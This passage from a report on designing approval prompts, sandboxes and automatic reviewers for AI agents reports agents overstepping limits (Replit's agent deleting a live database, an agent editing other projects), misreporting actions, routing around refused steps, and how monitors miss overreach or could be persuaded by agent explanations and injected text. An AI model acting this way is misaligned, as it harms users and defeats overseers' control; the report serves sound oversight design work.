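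Approving a whole tool takes one prompt, while narrower approvals take one for each new target. If the officer sends reports to five people at the auditor, approving each person separately takes five prompts. If the reports come from two folders and each approval covers one person and one folder, there could be ten. After that, prompts appear only for a new person or folder, so varied work adds more prompts than routine work.

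No study appears to have counted these extra prompts directly. ConLeash's result implies that fewer than 2% of benign calls in the benchmark caused an interruption, but it doesn't show how that rate compares with the rate when reviewers approve whole tools.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested much broader rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve each action, and another decided only the cases that an automatic reviewer referred to them. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

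The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved everything. Most of this reduction came from five harmless actions that fell outside the categories and ran automatically, rather than from the participants' choices. The group with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for the other group. The adjusted difference was uncertain, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

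After adjustment, the group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so overly generous rules were not the main cause. Yan compared complete designs, so the study can't explain why people with rules approved more at the prompt. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

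A rule about consequences also depends on software recognising which tools have those consequences. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their names and descriptions, though the experiment with participants didn't use it. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the missed tools to 11% but increased the wrongly stopped ones to 7%. If a product offers "Never send anything", it should list the tools the rule covers so the user can notice if one is missing.

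### Reviewing and revoking permission

People need to be able to find and cancel a standing approval long after they gave it. Cloudscape recommends recording each decision and its scope in the conversation. When a trusted tool runs without a prompt, the agent should show a confirmation there too. The guidance includes the label "Approved automatically", which would help the officer tell their own decisions from those made under a standing approval. But an approval that lasts for months may be hard to find in an old conversation, so the product also needs a single list of all standing approvals. Ideally, each entry would show the targets, the expiry date and when the agent last used the approval.

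Only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems learn rules from the user's decisions but don't let the user prevent or undo that learning. Commercial agents usually do better, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw folder access from within Claude Cowork. As far as they could tell, the user had to rely on the operating system or uninstall the app.

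A "Remove" button can mislead users even when it works, because another permission may still allow the same access. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system with a dashboard of granted permissions, but the system leaves users to manage these overlaps. Suppose the officer has allowed the agent to email Maria Keller and, separately, everyone at the auditor where she works. Removing the first permission would not stop the agent from emailing her, so the dashboard should warn the officer: "The agent can still email Maria Keller under another permission."

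## How often to ask, and what attention costs

Narrower approvals, flagged destinations and fuller cards all use up the reviewer's attention, and people give a prompt less attention the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and it can affect careful reviewers too. If a finance officer has approved fifty emails and all of them were fine, it is natural to expect the same of the next one, even if that one copies in Lindqvist.

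Research on older kinds of prompt found similar behaviour. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. They also cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate without much thought. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. A request to pay a new supplier should therefore look different from a request to open a file.

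Agents make habituation more likely because they ask for approval so often. An Android user saw the permission screen once for each app, but Wang and colleagues write that a single instruction to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts.

### How practitioners handle the prompts

The October 2026 study *Let the Agent Do It?* combined interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some said they focused on one part of the request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

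About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice or admit this. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that constant clicking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines also reduce attention, and one developer described reading nothing with three hours left to deliver.

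Most practitioners said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges (76.6%), or when it was unexpected (63.6%). These are self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may not reflect how people actually behave.

The study warns against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some products learn from past decisions which actions to allow automatically. If the officer approves forty emails quickly out of fatigue, such a product could treat those approvals as lasting permission.

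### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

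The company got better evidence from an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and they had no files of their own to lose. They may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The decline during the session fits habituation, but the testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

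Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, which the agent can use to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A designer who adds a prompt for a small risk may therefore lose the user's attention when a serious risk comes up.

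### A thousand requests: an illustrative example

The study of the ledger interface by Hossain and colleagues, which links a proposed action to the earlier steps behind it, gives enough figures for a rough estimate of these costs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and reviewers behave as the study's participants did. The first two rows below follow from the study's rates. The third adds a hypothetical filter that runs 900 requests automatically and sends the other 100, including nine of the unsafe ones, to the reviewer.

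| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt for all 1,000 | 4.5 of 10 | about 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Ledger for all 1,000 | 7.6 of 10 | about 140 | 9.2 hours |
| Ledger for the 100 selected requests | 6.8 of 10 | about 13 | 55 minutes |

If every request needs approval, only about one refusal in 20 stops something unsafe, whichever prompt the reviewer sees. Reviewers catch more unsafe requests with the ledger, but they take about twice as long. For a reviewer who gets 40 prompts a day, that is about 22 minutes instead of 11. These times are approximate because they are the median decision time multiplied by the number of prompts. They also exclude the time people need to get back to the work they were doing.

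The detailed prompt is much more useful when the reviewer sees it rarely. In the third row, one unsafe action runs without a prompt, but the reviewer still stops more unsafe actions than with a conventional prompt for every action, and takes about a fifth of the time. If the filter sent the reviewer only five of the ten unsafe requests, however, the reviewer would stop about 3.8 of them, fewer than with the conventional prompt.

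The estimates in all three rows are probably optimistic, because unsafe requests were far more common in the study than in this example. Participants refused 8.3% of benign proposals with the conventional prompt, whereas Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all requests. If reviewers using the conventional prompt caught dangerous requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop one or two of the ten.

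### Sorting actions by risk

Designers have several ways to ask less often, and each gives up some control. Wang and colleagues analysed 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as well as the 21 production systems, and compared the effort each type of safeguard requires of users with the protection it offers. They found none that combines low effort with strong protection. Approving individual actions takes a lot of effort and gives strong protection. Setting boundaries in advance, such as permitted folders, is moderate in both effort and protection. Written policies can give fairly strong protection but are hard for ordinary users to write.

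Their high rating for approval makes sense if it refers to control, since a sensitive action can't run until someone agrees. But approval protects less if that person has stopped reading the prompts, which Anthropic's experiment suggests can happen within a single session.

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to divide actions into risk tiers. Claude Code's automatic mode has three, as Anthropic describes them:

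1. Reading and searching files, along with anything the user's own narrow rules allow, runs immediately.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to an automatic reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

A product could send the third tier to a person instead. The tiers broadly match what practitioners want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to allow read-only access than other kinds, 81.3% were more willing if the access had clear limits, and 56.1% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

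Their answers also show that dividing actions into reading and writing is too simple. Although reading a file doesn't change it, 61.7% of respondents would never let an agent read sensitive data. An agent that has read a payroll file can repeat the contents in an email, so the first tier needs an exception for sensitive files. Deletion is harder to assign to a tier, because 23.4% would never allow it while others would if they could restore the file. The study suggests showing whether an action can be reversed, and asking for extra confirmation when it can't.

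Tiers save reviewers' attention only if software can identify which actions are safe. Weng's analyser labelled 87.0% of ordinary commands "uninspectable", so sending all of those to a person would produce almost as many prompts as asking about every command.

### Limiting the agent with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces prompts because the agent can work freely inside it and needs approval only for work that requires something outside it.

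The limits often don't fit the work. Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports of mishandled files at least partly to this mismatch. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or building a program. The harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent could still delete project files or leak a password stored among them.

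Zhong and colleagues compared six coding harnesses. Two had a sandbox on by default but could fall back to running commands outside it, three had one that the user had to turn on, and one had none. Maintenance may be part of the reason, since Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration.

Users also tend to loosen an agent's limits over time. Each "always allow" lets the agent do a little more without asking, and Wang and colleagues found no systematic way for products to tighten the limits again. They cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Investigators traced the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent access to production systems during development work.

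If a test fails because it needs one file outside the sandbox, the harness could offer to open only that file rather than to remove all the limits. The reviewer would give up less protection, and the next test that needed the same file wouldn't trigger a prompt.

### Approving a whole plan

An agent can also show its plan at the start and ask for one approval instead of twenty. People seem to take this decision more seriously. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

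The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that reviewing them catches more dangerous actions. A plan contains many choices, and a developer may reject it just because they prefer a different method. Rejecting a plan also wastes no work, since the agent hasn't started yet. Still, a reviewer who rejects four plans in ten is evidently reading them, while one who approves 97% of commands may not be.

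However, a plan is the agent's own description of its work, and it can be wrong in the same ways. A normal line in a plan, such as "Send the third-quarter summary to the auditor", wouldn't reveal that the email copies in Lindqvist. The agent may not have chosen the recipients when the officer approves the plan.

The harness can handle this by turning the approved plan into limits. If the officer approved one email to Maria Keller, the agent could send that email without another prompt, but a second recipient would trigger one. The limits must be narrow enough to fit the task. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too.

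### Scheduling checks during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the frequency of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including travel booking and image editing. The agents usually finished the task before anyone checked the result, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. When something was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

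The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported doing and what it did. In one case, the activity list recorded that the agent had clicked July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

Their model chooses the checks that minimise the total time this process is likely to take. Suppose that the user last checked step *i* and the next check is at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

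*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) · [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time the check takes, and *P* is the probability that every step since the last check was correct. If they were all correct, the remaining work takes *V*(*j*), the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end. The sum covers the cases where the first error was at step *m*, for each *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *F*(*m*) is the probability of each case. *D*(*m*) is the time to find that error, *K*(*m*) the time to explain the correction, and *R*(*m*) the time the agent takes to redo the steps from *m* to *j*. *V*(*m* − 1) is the shortest expected time from the last correct step to the end.

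The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to check. How often to check depends heavily on the agent's reliability. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, ten steps in a row will all be correct only about 60% of the time, so checks along the way are worth the interruption. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%, and the agent can work for longer between checks.

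Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. It reduced average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The study didn't compare it with approval before every action, so it doesn't show how many approval prompts a designer could safely remove.

The model also has a different purpose from an approval prompt. It schedules checks after the steps have run, which works for cropping a photograph but not for sending a spreadsheet to a stranger. It measures only time, so an email to the wrong company counts only as the minutes needed to correct and resend it. It also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, although participants in the first study failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. A designer could use such a schedule for reversible work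 and still require approval before every irreversible step.

### Automatic reviewers

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions start in this mode on every plan. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Wang and colleagues' counts date from before this change.

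The reviewer in Anthropic's design is a model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block an action when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons through the decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

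The second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The company tested the system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues had raised this objection to automatic reviewers in general. A model can compare an action only with what the user wrote, and people rarely write down everything they would refuse.

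When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The harness asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids many interruptions, but the user may not know what the agent tried. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent continue another way and couldn't tell whether it still respected those refusals. The study recommends letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. When the harness asks for help, the prompt could also list the blocked actions, because a person learns more from seeing three attempts to send the same file than from seeing only the latest.

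### Why the reviewer doesn't see the agent's prose

Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it, and the reviewer might believe the claim. Without the explanations, the reviewer has to judge the action against the user's own words.

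The reviewer doesn't see the results of tool calls either, such as the text of web pages and files. This is mainly a defence against prompt injection. If a web page contains instructions to send a password file to an unknown address, the reviewer never reads them, but it can still see that the agent is about to send passwords somewhere the user didn't mention. This partly answers another of Wang and colleagues' objections, that an attacker who can mislead the agent can probably mislead its reviewer too.

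Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. Given only the tool calls, it caught the most, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the user's messages in what the reviewer sees.

This arrangement loses some useful information. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. A human reviewer would have the same difficulty if the prompt showed only the tool call.

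### Manual and automatic approval compared

Anthropic reports that harmful actions were less common in Claude Code's auto mode than with manual approval. It had a model rate sessions from May and June 2026 on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, the agent did something rated at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. This happened in 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

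These percentages come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, in accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they don't apply to ordinary sessions. Auto mode was optional at the time, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The safety system may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

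The experiment with paid testers is a fairer comparison because the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw. The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers caught six that the reviewer missed, so asking them to check everything it approved would have added very little. But these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 real cases often depended on what the user meant.

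Outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode have produced very different error rates. Apollo Research's synthetic attacks got past an improved version 7% of the time. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with deliberately borderline tasks, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

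An automatic reviewer can also refer doubtful cases to a person. In Yan's experiment, the model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks. Like Anthropic's reviewer, it received the user's task and the proposed action but not the assistant's side of the conversation.

Participants still approved 46.1% of those seven actions. People who had to decide on all 18 actions themselves let through 40.3%. Seeing fewer prompts evidently didn't make participants stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

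Both groups read the same neutral descriptions, so participants with the automatic reviewer didn't learn why it had referred an action to them. Half of them approved travel insurance that wasn't part of the task. A prompt that said "You did not ask for travel insurance" might have led more of them to refuse, but the experiment didn't test prompts that gave the reason.
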